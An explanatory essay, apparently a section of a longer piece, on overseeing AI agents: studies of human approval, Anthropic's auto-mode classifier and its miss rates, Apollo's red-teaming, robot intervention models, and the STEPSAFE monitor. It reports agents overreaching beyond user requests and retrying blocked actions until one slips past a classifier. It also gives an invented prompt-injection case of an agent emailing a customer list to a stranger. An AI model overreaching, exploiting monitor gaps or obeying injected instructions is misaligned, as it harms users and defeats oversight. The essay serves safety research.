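People did better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, another had a model review them, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

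The group with rules let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions, or 60%. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", which returned the decision to them later, and they approved 133 of the 148 themselves. The group that judged every action stopped 20 percentage points more than the group with rules, and model review stopped 14.5 points more, which implies rates of about 60% and 54%. Yan's comparisons are uncertain by more than 11 points either way, so the gap between model review and the people who judged every action could be chance.

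Yan's participants had only 18 actions to judge, more than a third of them overreaching, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a HIRL overseer also faces rare dangers and long sessions once the agent has learned to avoid most catastrophes.

An approval prompt may not contain enough information for the user to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so even an attentive person could approve it and cause harm.

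Better approval prompts may help people reject unsafe actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares a log of the agent's actions with a screen that uses the same evidence to explain their consequences. People using the screen approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

### What the automatic reviewer caught

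Anthropic ran its classifier on the same 1,053 commands, and it stopped 937, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those. They stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier stopped but only 5% of the ones it missed, so those were also harder for people to catch.

The remaining 11% is still large. If an agent made ten dangerous attempts and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be 69%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an attack where a setup instruction looks ordinary but downloads a malicious package.

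Anthropic had published less favourable results in March 2026. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage decides quickly and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action more carefully and may allow it.

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly stopped | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
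| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage has the same effect as raising the Blocker's threshold. It reduced wrongly stopped actions from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but let more dangerous actions through. A developer might turn the classifier off if it wrongly stopped 850 actions in every 10,000. Saunders and colleagues made the opposite choice in HIRL, accepting more wrongly stopped actions so that fewer dangerous ones got through.

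The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which includes the 11% miss rate from August, so the two results do not show that the classifier improved. They also measure different things, because the August commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 cases were real actions in which the agent had tried to help but had gone further than the user wanted. An Anthropic employee had denied each of these actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

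In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. HIRL defines a catastrophic action as one that is unacceptable under any circumstances, so this problem hardly arises there. Anthropic has since added a similar category, hard denies, for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier is supposed to block these even if the user asks for them.

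Some actions never reach the classifier. In the March design, the agent could edit files inside the project without review, because the developer could inspect and undo the edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the system on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because of these unreviewed edits.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks, and a language model graded the harm.

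### How the agent responds to a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. This resembles action pruning in Road Runner, where the agent had to choose again after a block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program brings in the user. This limits how long an agent can keep trying, but three attempts may be enough to get an action past the classifier. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three got through.

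The agent in Road Runner had millions of frames to learn where the Blocker failed. A deployed coding agent does not practise against its classifier like this, but it can reason about why an action failed and try another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what denying an action means when the agent can get the same result another way.

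Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It hides the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. But if the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to tell without this information whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

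Anthropic then hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to find attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use may be different.

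By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review of sensitive operations. When Anthropic's servers perform the review and return no verdict on an action, the program blocks it. This protects against technical failures, but not against a classifier that is confident and wrong.

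### What a classifier would learn from inattentive people

If Anthropic's testers had been HIRL overseers, they would have labelled 910 dangerous commands as safe and 143 as dangerous. Similar labelling mistakes had already weakened the early Blocker in Road Runner.

A Blocker trained with cross-entropy learns to estimate how often the human would block an action. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, the score that minimizes the Blocker's loss on a typical dangerous command is about 0.14. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, it would let all such commands through.

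A lower threshold can correct for this if people miss dangerous commands at random. If they also reject 3% of safe commands, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach, safe commands score about 0.03 and dangerous ones about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.08 separates them. But if all the labels came from people who had already seen 50 prompts, dangerous commands would score only about 0.05, and small errors in the scores would be enough to confuse them with safe ones.

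Changing the Blocker's threshold does not help it catch dangers that people consistently fail to recognise. If everyone approves a harmful setup script because it looks routine, the Blocker learns to give it the same score as a harmless one. More labels from the same people would only make the Blocker more confident in this mistake.

Past approvals are an obvious source of training data. Yan describes earlier research on predicting people's decisions about access to their data from their previous ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. The study concludes that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or habit instead of trust.

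Researchers could also adapt Anthropic's experiment to check human overseers before a Blocker learns from them. A program could occasionally show the overseer a known catastrophic action that it would never carry out, and record whether the overseer stopped it. If the overseer stopped a smaller share of these actions as a session went on, the researchers could end the session early or discard its later labels. This check would not reveal dangers that the researchers had failed to think of.

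### Learned intervention on real robots

Robotics researchers have come closer to HIRL's original setting, because their agents learn by reinforcement while a human can intervene. In *UniIntervene* (June 2026), a learned model takes over many of these interventions. A separate network estimates the robot's progress, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, and a program marks the moments in earlier recordings where progress stalled or fell. The model learns when to intervene from these marked moments rather than from human vetoes.

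While the robot is training, the model predicts a risk score based on the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × [(ε − ΔV₀) + γ(ε − ΔV₁) + … + γ⁷(ε − ΔV₇)]

ΔV₀ is the change in progress at the latest step, ΔV₁ is the change one step earlier, and so on. The expected progress per step, ε, is 0.005, and γ is 0.9, so recent steps count for more. The model intervenes when R is zero or higher, which means the robot's recent progress has averaged no more than 0.005 per step.

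Suppose the robot is at V = 0.4 (an invented figure). If it has gained 0.01 at each of the last eight steps, R is about −0.017 and the robot carries on. If it has gained nothing, R is about +0.017, and the model finds a similar situation in its memory, picks a more advanced state that the robot reached from there, and steers the robot towards it.

Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, humans controlled the robot for 14.6% of its training steps, compared with 34.3% under the earlier method HIL-SERL. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. But the formula measures only progress, so a robot about to damage something while progressing quickly would not trigger an intervention.

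In *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), the program that decides when to intervene learns during the robot's training instead of beforehand. At each decision point, it chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the robot to the path of a successful demonstration, and a controller that follows a plan written for the task. The program regularly lets the robot act unassisted to measure how much the robot has learned. In a task that involved moving a ring, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time early in training and 91% by the end.

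Humans rarely took over, but humans and assisting programs together controlled 56% of the steps. The program that assigns control learns from the task reward minus small penalties for using assistance, with no separate term for harm. In a game like Road Runner, where dying can raise the score, such a program might not learn to prevent the deaths.

The person who stays as a safety backstop can override all three controllers, and did so mainly early in training, when the inexperienced robot could enter unsafe states. In HIRL the human would then leave, but here one person could watch a whole run, because the runs took only 29 to 131 minutes of effective training time. In the shortest run, a human controlled the robot for only about 170 of roughly 18,000 steps. As long as training stays this short, the human can deal with the rare dangers while a program handles the routine corrections.

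### Stopping an agent just before the harm

A monitor that stops an agent at the first sign of risk interrupts a lot of legitimate work, but one that waits too long cannot prevent the harm. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to choose between letting an agent continue, asking the user a question and stopping the agent. It marked three points in each recorded run that ended in harm: the first visible sign of risk, the action that breaks the rules, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

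In an invented example, an agent reads a customer list to write a report, then finds a web page that tells it to send the list to a stranger. During training, the monitor would receive these scores for its possible decisions:

| The agent's next action | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the customer list, as the user requested | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Look up the stranger's address | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
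| Attach the list to an email to the stranger without permission | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Send the email | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Interrupting the agent before any sign of risk is a mistake. Once the risk is visible, asking the user about it is the best response, because they may have a good explanation. At the last step, only stopping the agent earns a positive score.

In tests, a small version of the monitor first intervened at the last point at which it could prevent the harm, or one action before it, in 59.1% of unsafe runs. In another 19.5% it intervened earlier, which prevented the harm but may have interrupted useful work or been a false alarm. It missed the remaining 21.3%.

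Gu and colleagues also compared monitors on five sets of recorded runs, 4,033 in total.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |

ShieldAgent and AgentDoG missed the fewest harms but interrupted most of the safe runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are general-purpose language models that Gu and colleagues instructed to act as monitors. Claude Code's classifier also uses Sonnet 5 by default, but with different instructions, so its results could differ.

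These figures are percentages of whole runs, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% is a percentage of single actions. A classifier that wrongly stopped a random 0.4% of actions would interrupt about a third of safe 100-action runs. Anthropic's classifier therefore isn't necessarily less disruptive than these monitors.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marked the last preventable steps. If it marked a step too late, the test would count an intervention as timely even though the harm had already happened. Gu and colleagues found that monitors scored similarly whether or not timing counted, and took this as evidence that the labels were accurate. But the labels could be off by a step or two without changing that result much.

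The tests also used recorded runs, which play out the same way until the monitor intervenes and then end. A live agent might respond to being stopped by sending the customer list another way, and the monitor would then have to detect the danger again.
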